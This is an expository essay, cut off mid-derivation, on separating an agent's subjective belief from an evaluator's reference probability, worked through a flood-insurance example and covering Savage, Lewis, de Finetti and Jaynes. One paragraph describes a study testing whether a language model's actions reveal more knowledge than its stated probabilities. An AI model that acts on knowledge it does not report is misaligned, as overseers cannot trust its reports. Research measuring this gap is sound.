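# Objective and Subjective Beliefs in Decisions under Uncertainty: Separating an Agent's Belief from a Reference Probability

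## The two probabilities in a decision

Decision theory is the study of how people choose and how they should choose. Much of it concerns decisions under uncertainty, where the result depends on something the chooser does not know. For example, a homeowner has to accept or refuse flood insurance before knowing whether the river will rise. The usual advice is to give each possibility a probability and take the option that does best on average. But the probability of a flood that the homeowner acts on may differ from the one an insurer, regulator or economist would give when looking at the same choice.

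The homeowner chooses using a probability q, called the *belief*. The *evaluator* judges that choice using a probability p, called the *reference probability*. Many economists call q the subjective belief and p the objective one. Any difference between q and p is a *mismatch*.

*Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, traces how theorists came to the two probabilities in different ways. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of choice for situations where the probabilities are given, as in a casino. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage started from choices alone and proved that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though they had their own probabilities. The formula for an option's value is the same in both theories.

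### States, acts, outcomes and utility

A *state* is a complete description of whatever the agent is uncertain about. In the simplest flood problem, the two states are flood and no flood. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with and cares about. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. For example, declining the insurance gives a heavy loss if the flood comes and no loss if it does not.

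Choosing an act should not change how likely the states are. The flood problem meets this condition because buying insurance does not affect the river's height. It would fail the condition if the state were "water in the house" and insured owners stopped maintaining their flood barriers, because neglect would make that state more likely. The solution is to define the state as the river's height and treat neglecting the barriers as part of the act.

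*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an example about an umbrella to show that utilities must do more than rank outcomes. Rain has probability 0.6. A walker gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The decision depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes it.

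For a *risk-neutral* agent, each extra unit of money adds the same utility, so amounts of money can be used in place of utilities. Most people are not risk-neutral when the stakes are large. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its average payoff is 10,000 ducats for any buyer, but a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 for it and a pauper cannot.

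The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, each weighted by the probability of its state. Write f for the act, f(s) for the outcome it gives in state s, and u for utility. The same act then has two values:

$$V_q(f)=\sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_p(f)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Under *subjective expected utility*, the agent picks the act with the highest $V_q$, so we can use $V_q$ to explain or predict what the agent does. The evaluator can use $V_p$ to judge how good that choice was. Both sums use the agent's utilities. If the evaluator changed the utilities as well as the probabilities, a gap between the two values would mix disagreement about the river with disagreement about what is worth having.

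### The owner who declines

Suppose a flood would cost a risk-neutral owner 100, and a policy that covers the whole loss costs 5. The owner believes the probability of a flood is q = 0.02, and the evaluator's reference probability is p = 0.10.

| Act | If flood | If no flood | Value under q | Value under p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Decline | −100 | 0 | −2 | −10 |

The owner believes that declining insurance has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than the price of 5, so the owner declines. The evaluator expects a loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so the evaluator considers declining worse than insuring by 5.

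That figure of 5 is an average taken before anyone knows the weather. An owner who declines the policy has a 0.9 probability of saving the premium of 5 and a 0.1 probability of being 95 worse off than with the policy, so the average loss from declining is 0.1 × 95 − 0.9 × 5 = 5. Whether a flood occurs therefore does not by itself show whether the owner decided well.

The owner buys the policy if their belief is above 5/100 = 0.05 and declines it if their belief is below that. An owner who believed 0.06 would still differ from the evaluator, but would buy the policy.

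*Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for American homes. It takes expected damage from the First Street Foundation's flood model and finds about 2.2 million at-risk homes whose annual premium was no higher than their expected annual loss. In a standard insurance model, a risk-averse household in that position should cover the house in full. About 88 per cent had less than full cover, and the expected uninsured loss averaged 7,208 dollars a year.

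We cannot infer from these data that all of those households have q = 0.02. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues count a household as underinsured whatever the reason, which may be a wrong belief or a lack of cash. About 23 per cent of the underinsured homes already had the most cover that the federal programme sells, 250,000 dollars. A choice that looks bad under p is weak evidence about q until someone has ruled out the other explanations.

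An agent's belief can also exceed the reference probability. Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020), in *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, surveyed 1,848 homeowners and found that many overestimated the probability of a flood and underestimated how high the water could get. Underestimating the water level is an error about the outcome, not the state, and it can hide the error about probability. For example, an owner who believes a flood has probability 0.20 but would do only 20 of damage expects to lose 4 and declines a policy priced at 5, even though the owner's probability is twice the evaluator's.

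### What "objective" can mean

The formula for $V_p$ does not specify what kind of probability p is. People who call p objective may mean a physical chance, the support that shared evidence gives, or a choice that one can defend to others.

A *physical chance* is a property of a system in the world, regardless of what anyone believes about it. The standard example is the chance that a radium atom decays within a given time. The physical chance of the flood would be a fact about this river, its weather and its banks.

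A probability based on shared evidence can be far from the physical chance even when nobody has reasoned badly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), points out that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1. Evidential probability also doesn't depend on what people happen to believe, since the evidence may count strongly against something everyone is certain of. Suppose a dike has a crack that no inspector has found. The crack raises the physical chance of a flood but doesn't change the probability on the evidence. An evaluator who used the physical chance would be faulting the owner for not knowing about the crack. Some philosophers doubt that evidence determines a single number, or even that evidential probabilities exist, so an evaluator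 who uses one relies on a disputed assumption.

Published "objective" probabilities are often only partly objective. The Dutch survey, for example, used the legal safety standard for local dikes, which was once in 1,250 or once in 2,000 years where its respondents lived. Homeowners and officials can all look up this standard, but it is a target for builders, and a given dike may be stronger or weaker.

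The remaining sense applies to a choice and does not require people to agree on a probability. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right. They concede in a footnote that "intersubjective" would be more precise, because the definition does not refer to an external truth. If one hydrologist puts the probability of the flood at 0.06 and another at 0.15, the owner can defend the policy to both, since both figures are above 0.05. If the lower estimate were 0.03, the owner could not defend the policy to that hydrologist, even if the flood had a definite physical chance.

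### What a belief is

Claims about q describe the agent, not the river. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with the statement that about 80 per cent of birds fly, which is about the world and could be checked by counting. If we say instead that an agent believes to degree 0.8 that a particular bird, Tweety, flies, we are describing the agent, and watching Tweety take off does not make our statement false.

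An agent's subjective probability can be understood as a mental state or as a summary of the agent's behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of a man who walks to Starbucks for a cappuccino. He wants coffee, and he believes that there is coffee at Starbucks and none in his office. Mentalism treats that belief as a real state of his mind, as real as electrons, which physicists cannot see directly. Behaviourism treats it as a compact description of what he does. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take the behaviourist view, and they treat two theories that predict the same choices as one theory. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and pans as evidence, but their subject is how people lived. This answer seems right, though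 it does not show that minds contain anything as exact as a probability of 0.02.

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, draws the same distinction for probabilities, between *constructivism*, which defines a person's probability by their preferences, and *realism*, which uses preferences only to measure it. If the owner, who is risk-neutral, would pay at most 2 for the policy, then q = 2/100 = 0.02. A constructivist holds that having this belief consists in being disposed to pay that much, while a realist treats the price as a measurement of the belief, which may be inaccurate. Neth leans towards a position in between, on which people really do find one event more probable than another, and the exact numbers are a way of representing those comparisons.

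This affects how an evaluator can criticize a bad choice. Neth observes that if we infer a person's probability by assuming that they already maximize expected utility, telling them to do so can never be useful advice. The owner's choice always maximizes $V_q$, so any criticism must be based on p. Suppose an owner sincerely believes that the probability of a flood is 0.10 but never got round to buying the policy. The probability inferred from this choice is below 0.05, even though the owner's opinion is higher. A reminder might therefore help this owner, but a better flood map would not.

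Recent work applies the behavioural reading to large language models, whose inner states are in dispute. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. "Belief" is therefore useful here as a summary of behaviour, but the results leave open whether it is also a mental state.

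The probability an agent reports may differ from both its belief and the reference probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's actions still correlate with the truth after controlling for the probability it stated. If they do, and the model is rational, it must know more than it has said. The same test would work on homeowners. If, among owners who all state a flood probability of 0.02, those whose houses later flood had bought insurance more often, then something besides that stated probability guided their decisions.

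### How far apart two probabilities are

The plain difference between 0.10 and 0.02 is 0.08, the same as between 0.58 and 0.50, although the first pair disagree by a factor of five about how often floods come. A measure that registers this is the *KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. It is the average, under one probability, of the log ratio between that probability and another:

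$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

For the owner and the evaluator,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02}+0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.98}\approx 0.161-0.077=0.084.$$

It is zero only when the two probabilities agree. The order matters: averaging under q instead gives D(q‖p) ≈ 0.051, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. (Bacchus and colleagues call the same quantity cross-entropy, a name that machine-learning researchers now mostly use for something else.)

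The divergence of 0.084 measures how fast flood records would favour p over q. If floods occur independently each year with probability 0.10, each year of records adds 0.084 on average to the log of the odds in favour of p over q. Starting from even odds, it takes about 36 years to reach 20 to 1, so an owner can believe q = 0.02 for a long time without being obviously wrong. The Dutch survey also had a box for people who thought their house would never flood. Someone who means that literally has q = 0, and the divergence from any positive p is infinite.

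KL divergence contains no utilities, so it cannot measure the loss from a mismatch. For example, moving the owner's belief from 0.02 to 0.04 reduces D(p‖q) from 0.084 to 0.034, but the owner still declines and still loses 5 by the evaluator's calculation.

In assessing a decision like this one, the evaluator should choose p and say what kind of probability it is before looking closely at the agent. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever p makes the choice look foolish or wise. The evaluator should then infer q from what the agent does and says, and test whether q actually differs from p or an unusual preference only makes it seem to. After that, the evaluator can compute the loss from any mismatch. The evaluator should judge the agent last, because a loss of 5 under p is a reason to criticise the owner only if p was the right probability to hold them to.

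## Choosing the reference probability

The flood example has so far assumed the evaluator's p = 0.10. An evaluator could get such a figure from a known physical chance, past floods, a statistical model, an expert, or their own prior opinion. These sources can give different figures for the same house. Insurance is worth its price only if p is above 0.05, so the choice of source can affect whether the owner was wrong to decline.

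### Known chances

A known chance is the easiest p to defend, but few decisions involve one. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007), in *Probabilities in Economic Modeling*, give state lotteries and casino games as the typical cases of known chances.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for how a known chance should guide belief. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), calls it the *Principal Principle*:

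$$C(A \mid XE) = x.$$

A is an event, such as a flood this year. X is the proposition that the chance of A, at a given time, is x. E is any further evidence compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. C is a reasonable set of degrees of belief, or *credences*, for someone who has no evidence yet. So an owner who is sure that the chance of a flood is 0.10, and has only admissible evidence, should have a credence of 0.10 in a flood.

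Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only through A's chance. Lewis imagines a lopsided coin that has landed heads 86 times in 100. Someone who remains certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent should still believe in heads to degree 50 per cent, because the past tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. Testimony from a reliable witness who saw today's toss land heads is inadmissible, because it bears directly on the outcome. Likewise, old flood records are admissible in January, but a neighbour's call in March about water in the street is not. Lewis did not define admissibility, but gave conditions that are usually sufficient for it. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, counts the lack of a definition as a defect, because the principle's content depends on a notion philosophers disagree about.

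The principle also applies to someone who is unsure of the chance. Lewis's example is a person who gives credence 27 per cent to a coin's chance of heads being 50 per cent, 22 per cent to its being 35 per cent, and 51 per cent to its being 80 per cent. Their credence in heads should be

$$0.27\times 0.50+0.22\times 0.35+0.51\times 0.80=0.62.$$

None of the three hypotheses gives a chance of 0.62. Likewise, an evaluator's p can be a sensible average even if nobody thinks the river's chance is p.

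Chances also change over time. Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42 per cent chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance is down to 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and up to 78 per cent at 11:45 after some luck. An evaluator who uses a chance therefore has to specify its time, and the natural choice is when the owner decided.

### Frequencies and the reference class

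When nobody knows the chance of an event, an evaluator can estimate it from how often similar events have happened. Gilboa and colleagues accept this for many insurance problems, where public records cover enough comparable cases. But the observed frequency can differ from the true chance. Suppose the owner's street flooded in 4 of the last 40 years, which gives p = 0.10. If the true yearly chance were only 0.05, the street would still flood at least 4 times in 40 years about 14 per cent of the time, so this record does not prove that the policy was worth buying.

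The evaluator also has to choose a *reference class*, the group of houses to count. The same house belongs to many such groups. Suppose the records are as follows:

| Houses counted | Share flooded per year (p) | Expected loss without insurance | Declining, compared with insuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.02 | 2 | Better by 3 |
| Town | 0.06 | 6 | Worse by 1 |
| Street | 0.10 | 10 | Worse by 5 |

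All three counts may be accurate. An owner who believes q = 0.02 has no mismatch with the regional figure but a large mismatch with the street's figure.

As the reference class gets narrower, it soon contains too few records to estimate a probability. Gilboa and colleagues describe Ann, an admissions officer who wants the probability that an applicant will finish a degree. The success rate for all students includes many who are unlike this applicant, while a search for students who match in every respect would probably find none. Similarly, if the evaluator counts only houses with the same doorstep height, drains and distance from the river, the class may contain only the owner's house. Including more houses from the same town adds little independent evidence, because one flood hits many of them at once. A town with 3,000 houses and 40 years of records has 120,000 house-years of data but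 perhaps only six floods.

Bacchus and colleagues studied a rule that makes this choice automatically. It treats every possible world as equally likely and discards those that conflict with the information. The degree of belief in a statement is then the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Under this rule, statistics about a more specific class take priority, and irrelevant details have no effect. The rule can also be used when it is uncertain which class applies. In their example, a birdwatcher is 80 per cent sure that a bird was red, and 70 per cent of red birds and 10 per cent of other birds are cardinals. The degree of belief that the bird was a cardinal is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. An evaluator unsure whether a house lies on the low side of the street could average in the same way. However, treating all worlds as equally likely is a strong assumption that needs its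 own defence.

### Models and experts

A *statistical model* can combine the street's record with the town's. Streets in one town share a river, so each street's floods are some evidence about the others. Suppose the evaluator counts the town's rate of 0.06 as 2.4 floods in 40 years of observation. Adding the street's 4 floods in 40 years gives p = 6.4/80 = 0.08. The more the town's streets differ, the less weight the town's rate should get.

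Models are most useful for floods worse than any on record. Hydrologists can fit a curve to the river's yearly peaks and use it to estimate how often the water will pass a given height. For such floods, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there is little or no data. It will also be wrong if the river has changed since the records began, for instance because a town upstream has paved over its fields. An evaluator can test a model on years not used to fit it, although a few decades contain too few severe floods for a strong test.

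An *expert* can use facts that no dataset contains, such as the look of a particular dike. The best reason to trust an expert is a record of good forecasts, which people without a professional title can also have. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, recounts that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had his students assign probabilities to football results and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football. To assess a hydrologist, the evaluator should check how often a flood followed when the hydrologist gave a probability of 0.10. Such records are short when events are rare, and consulting several experts adds little if they all rely on the same model.

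### Chance, credence or what the agent knew

The evaluator may know things the owner did not, and perhaps neither knows the physical chance. In *Probability as a Guide to Life*, Beebee and Papineau (1997) ask which probability an agent should act on, given what the agent wants.

Some argue that an agent's own credence is not enough to determine whether her bets are good. For example, Betty believes to degree 0.9 that ordinary coins will land heads, so she risks large sums to win small ones. Her bets are bad even though they maximize her subjective expected utility.

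Beebee and Papineau also reject the physical chance as the reference probability. Suppose a machine makes device A or device B, each with probability 0.5. Device A prints "heads" with chance 0.8, and device B with chance 0.2. You have one of the devices but cannot tell which, and someone offers you a bet in which you win £2 if it prints "heads" and lose £1 otherwise. At a probability of 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = £0.50. If the device is a B, the chance of "heads" is 0.2 and the bet is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −£0.40. Beebee and Papineau hold that you should accept even then. They compare you with Dorinda, who has the same bet on a device that she knows has a chance of exactly 0.5. They argue that your bet is as good as hers, because hers may also turn out to be on a device that is about to print "tails".

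They conclude that the right degree of belief is the objective probability of the outcome *relative to what the agent knows about the set-up*. This probability is still a fact about the world, since devices from this machine would print "heads" with probability 0.5 whatever anyone thought. The agent's knowledge only determines which of many such facts applies. The principle helps in choosing a reference class. An owner who knows the address should not rely on the regional figure, and p should not take into account the undiscovered crack in the dike.

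Lewis can also reach 0.5 here, because that was the chance of "heads" before the machine chose a device. Beebee and Papineau then suppose that the device has already printed "heads" twice. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of "heads" next time is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^2\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2^2\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.8^2+0.5\times 0.2^2}=\frac{13}{17}\approx 0.76,$$

which was never the chance at any time. They concede that Lewis can get this answer too, by adding a separate rule for updating on evidence. Their other example is harder for him. Elspeth believes that the laws of nature fix every event in advance, and she has overwhelming evidence that coins like hers land heads nine times in ten. She thinks the chance of heads is already 0 or 1, and the Principal Principle does not tell her how to divide her credence between the two. Relative to what she knows, the probability is 0.9. This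 seems to me the better argument for their view, because evaluators should be able to use flood records without first deciding whether the weather is deterministic.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor published "Objective Decision Making" in 1983. In *Matters of metaphysics* (1991), a collection of his papers, he argues for an objective interpretation of decision theory as a guide to how people should choose. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, cites him for the objection that an agent whose probabilities are consistent and well supported, but inaccurate, may still fail to maximize expected benefit.

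Beebee and Papineau describe two answers that Mellor gave to cases like the machine. In an early book, he said that the chance depends on what counts as repeating the bet. It is 0.5 if each repetition uses a new device, and 0.2 or 0.8 if each uses the same one. Beebee and Papineau object that 0.5 is the right figure for someone who keeps betting on one device of unknown type. Mellor later said that the agent should act on 0.5 because it is the only one of these chances the agent knows. Beebee and Papineau reply that this is their own principle, and the two sides agree at least on this case.

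Judging people by what they knew need not reward ignorance, because their own probabilities can show that they should have found out more. Beebee and Papineau give an example with three boxes, one of which contains a ball, each with probability 1/3. You can stake £2 against £3 that the ball is in box 1. The expected return is £5 × 1/3 = £1.67, so you should decline. If you can look in box 3 first, you will find it empty two times in three. The bet then returns £2.50 on average, a gain of £0.50, so the option to look is worth 2/3 × £0.50 = £0.33. By the probabilities you had at the start, it was a mistake not to look. Similarly, an evaluator can criticize an owner who never asked about the dike, if asking was easy and the answer could have changed the decision.

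The evaluator also needs to allow for information that only the owner had. Bradley notes that it is rational to follow the chances only if they reflect at least as much information as we have, and the same should hold for p. An owner who has raised the doorstep by half a metre may have a better estimate than the street's record gives. The offer can also be evidence, as Beebee and Papineau point out about bets. If an insurer with good data charges an unusually high premium for one house, that is evidence to both the owner and the evaluator that the house is more likely to flood.

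### The evaluator's own prior

Sometimes no objective probability is available. Beebee and Papineau imagine a black box about which you know only that it makes coins. They hold that no degree of belief that its next coin will land heads is the correct one. Even then, an evaluator always has a *prior*, the probability they would give before seeing further evidence, but the owner may ask why the evaluator's prior should count for more than their own.

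De Finetti thought that every reference probability is in this position. His slogan in the 1970s was that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. On his view, even the probability that a uranium atom decays within a year is someone's degree of belief. Gillies contrasts him with Frank Ramsey, who arrived at the subjective theory independently but accepted that some probabilities are objective. If de Finetti is right, a mismatch is a disagreement between two people, and the evaluator cannot settle it by pointing to the true p.

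De Finetti still had to explain why it makes sense to talk about a coin's "unknown chance", and he used the idea of *exchangeability* to do so. A person treats a series of years as exchangeable if the probability they give to any pattern of flood and dry years depends only on the number of flood years. For example, they give flood–dry–dry the same probability as dry–dry–flood.

His *representation theorem* applies to anyone who holds such beliefs about an endless series of years. There is then exactly one way, μ, of spreading weight over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular pattern of n years with k floods,

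$$P(\text{pattern})=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

Someone who believes in chances would use the same formula, but would think that floods occur independently each year with an unknown chance θ, and would use μ for their credences about θ. De Finetti starts only with beliefs about floods and derives θ and μ from them. People who believe in chances and people who deny them can therefore agree on the probability of every pattern of floods.

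The theorem also explains why people with different priors come to agree. Suppose one evaluator spreads μ evenly from 0 to 1, so their first estimate is 0.5. Another starts at 0.02 and gives that opinion the weight of 50 years of data. After the street's 4 floods in 40 years, their estimates are

$$\frac{4+1}{40+2}\approx 0.119\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4+1}{40+50}\approx 0.056.$$

After 40 floods in 400 years, the two evaluators' estimates would be 0.102 and 0.091. With only 40 years of data, one estimate is still twice the other. The evaluators don't need to believe in a true chance for their estimates to converge, but neither can have begun by ruling out the values the data support.

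Exchangeability is itself a judgement, and it can be a bad one. If builders replaced the dike ten years ago, four floods before the work are different evidence from four floods since, so the order matters and the formula no longer applies. In *Bayesian chance*, Harper, Chow and Murray (2012) argue for adding de Finetti's convergence results to Lewis's account of chance. They don't treat de Finetti's results as a replacement for chance.

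### One prior for each state of information

The physicist E. T. Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that probabilities are in the mind, but disagreed that people may choose their priors freely. According to Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Jaynes held that a person's information at the start of a problem fixes one correct prior. He advised always writing P(A|I), where I is the background information, instead of P(A), so that anyone comparing two probabilities would notice if they rested on different information.

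Jaynes's main method for finding the prior was *maximum entropy*, which means choosing, from the distributions that fit the information, the one with the largest value of −Σ p ln p. This is the most evenly spread of them. Suppose the evaluator knows only that a year brings no flood, a shallow flood costing 50 or a deep flood costing 100, and that the average yearly damage is 10. Maximum entropy gives these states probabilities of about 0.826, 0.147 and 0.026, so the probability of some flood is 0.174. Anyone who uses this method with the same information and list of states must get the same answer.

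The weakness of maximum entropy is that the probabilities depend on how the evaluator divides up the states. If the evaluator splits deep floods into those by day and those by night, with the same damage, the probability of a flood falls to 0.163, although nobody has learned anything new about the river. The problem is worse without information about damage, because maximum entropy then reduces to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every state the same probability. The probability of a flood is 1/2 if the states are "flood" and "no flood", but 2/3 if they are "no flood", "shallow flood" and "deep flood". The method works well for dice, where symmetry makes the six faces the natural choice of states, but a river has no such symmetry.

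Even an agreed list of states may not be enough to settle the reference probability. Gillies points out that no standard probability can treat all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … as equally likely. If each number has the same positive probability, the probabilities add up to more than 1, and if each has probability 0, they add up to 0. De Finetti avoided this by giving up the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, but Gillies thinks that the rule is justified and that some numbers must therefore be more probable than others.

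Yudkowsky is sympathetic to Jaynes but accepts that nobody can reason without a prior. A person born with a prior of 0.9 for winning the lottery would see no reason to change it, and would use it to interpret whatever happened next. He still thinks most possible priors are wrong, but admits that he judges them by his own.

One can accept Lewis's principle without taking Jaynes's side, because indifference does not follow from it, as *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) argues. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) give Jaynes's side some support. They show that subjective Bayesians who let chances guide their beliefs can break ordinary standards of what is reasonable, and they argue that one version of objective Bayesianism avoids the problem. But it would take a further argument to show that the evidence about this river fixes a single p.

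### What to record about p

Jaynes's advice to write down the background information is useful whether or not he was right about priors. Before using p, an evaluator should record:

1. The exact event and period. A yearly probability of 0.10 becomes 0.65 over ten years if the years are independent.
2. The source of p, and whether the evaluator offers it as a physical chance, a frequency, a judgement of the evidence or a personal opinion.
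3. The information behind p and its date, noting what the owner knew, what the owner could have found out cheaply and what only the evaluator knew.
4. The reference class, the number of separate floods in its records, and the figures that the next wider and narrower classes would give.
5. The probability at which the best choice changes, which here is 0.05.

The last item shows how precise p has to be. The street's record gives 0.10, the model that adds the town's record gives 0.08, and the two priors lead to 0.119 and 0.056. All four estimates are above 0.05, so the evaluator can say that declining was the worse choice without deciding which estimate is best. The size of the loss is less certain, ranging from 0.6 to 6.9. The regional figure of 0.02 would reverse the verdict, but it ignores the address, which the owner knew.

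A single number is not defensible if equally well-informed estimates fall on both sides of 0.05 and there is no good reason to prefer one, or if the number comes only from indifference. Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin that many tosses have shown to be fair with a coin nobody has tested. Indifference gives 50 per cent for both, but many people would rather bet on the tested coin. If the evaluator's p rests only on indifference, like the figure for the untested coin, it is better to use a set of priors than to criticize the owner for disagreeing with one number.

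## Measuring the belief from bets and reports

The owner's belief of q = 0.02 has so far been an assumption. Declining a policy priced at 5 shows only that a risk-neutral owner's belief is below 0.05. An evaluator can find q by offering the owner more choices, or by asking for a probability and paying for accuracy.

### Savage's bets on the same prize

Savage defined "more likely" without using numbers. Suppose the owner can have a prize of 100 if the river floods this year, or the same prize if the town's football club wins the cup. An owner who prefers the bet on the cup must think the cup win more likely, since nothing else separates the two bets. Neth states the definition formally. If outcome b is better than outcome w, the agent finds event X at least as likely as event Y when

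$$\{b \text{ if } X,\; w \text{ otherwise}\}\;\succsim\;\{b \text{ if } Y,\; w \text{ otherwise}\},$$

where ≿ means "is at least as good as".

Ramsey's older method starts from utilities. If the agent likes an outcome m exactly as much as the bet on X, the probability of X is (u(m) − u(w))/(u(b) − u(w)). Neth objects that this method requires outcomes with very fine gradations of value, and that an agent who only distinguished "good" from "bad" could still have probabilities. Savage's comparison only requires b to be better than w.

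In 1954 Savage listed seven conditions on preferences, which he called postulates. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) go through them using bets on horses.

| Postulate | Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive | A ranking of all acts |
| P2, the *sure-thing principle* | If two acts have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome does not affect which act is better | Comparisons of likelihood that add up |
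| P3 | The better of two outcomes is better in every event that matters to the agent | Values that do not depend on the state |
| P4 | The size of the prize does not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on | Beliefs that do not depend on the prize |
| P5 | At least one outcome is better than another | Something to bet for |
| P6 | The states divide into parts so small that changing an act on any one of them never reverses a strict preference | Numerical probabilities |
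| P7 | If act f is no better than any outcome act g can give in an event, f is no better than g given that event | Acts with infinitely many outcomes |

Under P2, someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B should also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C", because a win for C pays the same either way. Under P4, someone who prefers betting on A to betting on B for a prize of 100 should still prefer betting on A when the prize is 200.

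P1 to P5 are enough to rank events by likelihood, but not to give them numbers. P6 adds the fine divisions needed for measurement. Suppose the owner finds all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. The owner prefers a bet on the flood to a bet that one of 20 chosen sequences comes up, but prefers the coin bet if it covers 21 sequences. Then q is between 20/1,024 ≈ 0.0195 and 21/1,024 ≈ 0.0205, and more tosses would narrow the range.

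Savage proved that an agent satisfies all seven postulates exactly when it ranks acts by their expected utility under some probability q and some bounded utility u. The probability q is unique as long as each outcome has the same utility in every state. The utility u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The probability is also atomless, so every event of positive probability contains events of every smaller probability. Like de Finetti, Savage saw no reason to require the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities.

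A measured probability of zero does not always mean that the agent thinks the event is impossible. Savage calls an event *null* if the agent is indifferent between all acts when it happens. Pawitan and Lee give the example of a man who does not care what happens to his wealth after he dies. Every life-threatening event is null for him, so its measured probability is zero, even though he knows he could die.

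### Known chances as a measuring scale

An atomless probability needs infinitely many states, so Savage's theorem does not apply directly to a problem with only "flood" and "no flood". In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann solved this by letting an act's outcome in each state be a lottery with known chances. Their acts are like bets on a horse race that pay out in roulette bets instead of cash.

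Anscombe and Aumann need fewer and simpler conditions:

- The agent can rank all acts.
- Mixing two acts with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- No act is infinitely better or worse than another.
- The agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that matters.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Write $f_s(x)$ for the chance that act f gives outcome x in state s. The agent then ranks acts by

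$$V(f)=\sum_s q(s)\sum_x f_s(x)\,u(x),$$

where q is again unique, and u is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

In the proof, the first three conditions make the value of an act a sum of separate terms, one for each state. Because the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state, each term uses the same utility u, multiplied by a weight $k_s$. The agent's belief in a state is that state's weight as a share of the total. If a given improvement adds 1 to an act's value in the flood state and 49 in the no-flood state, then the agent's belief in a flood is q = 1/(1 + 49) = 0.02.

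An evaluator can find the owner's *matching probability* by offering a choice between 100 if the river floods and 100 with a known chance r. The evaluator changes r until the owner has no preference, and that value of r is the matching probability.

| Known chance r | Owner chooses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lottery | q is below 0.10 |
| 0.01 | Bet on the flood | q is above 0.01 |
| 0.05 | Lottery | q is below 0.05 |
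| 0.03 | Lottery | q is below 0.03 |
| 0.015 | Bet on the flood | q is above 0.015 |
| 0.02 | Either | q = 0.02 |

At the last step, the two options have the same expected utility:

$$q\,u(100)+(1-q)\,u(0)=r\,u(100)+(1-r)\,u(0).$$

This is true only if r = q, whatever the owner's attitude to risk. The most the owner would pay for insurance is a less reliable measure of belief. Suppose an owner has 125, could lose 100 of it in a flood, and has utility equal to the square root of wealth. If this owner believes the probability of a flood is 0.02, they would pay up to about 2.75 for full cover. An evaluator who assumed risk neutrality would infer a belief of 0.0275.

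The evaluator can also ask for the matching probability directly and pay for an honest answer. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, use a method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The owner reports r, and a computer then draws a number z at random between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the owner gets the bet on the flood. If z is higher, the owner gets a lottery that wins the same prize with chance z. The owner's overall chance of winning is

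$$\int_0^r q\,dz+\int_r^1 z\,dz = rq+\frac{1-r^2}{2},$$

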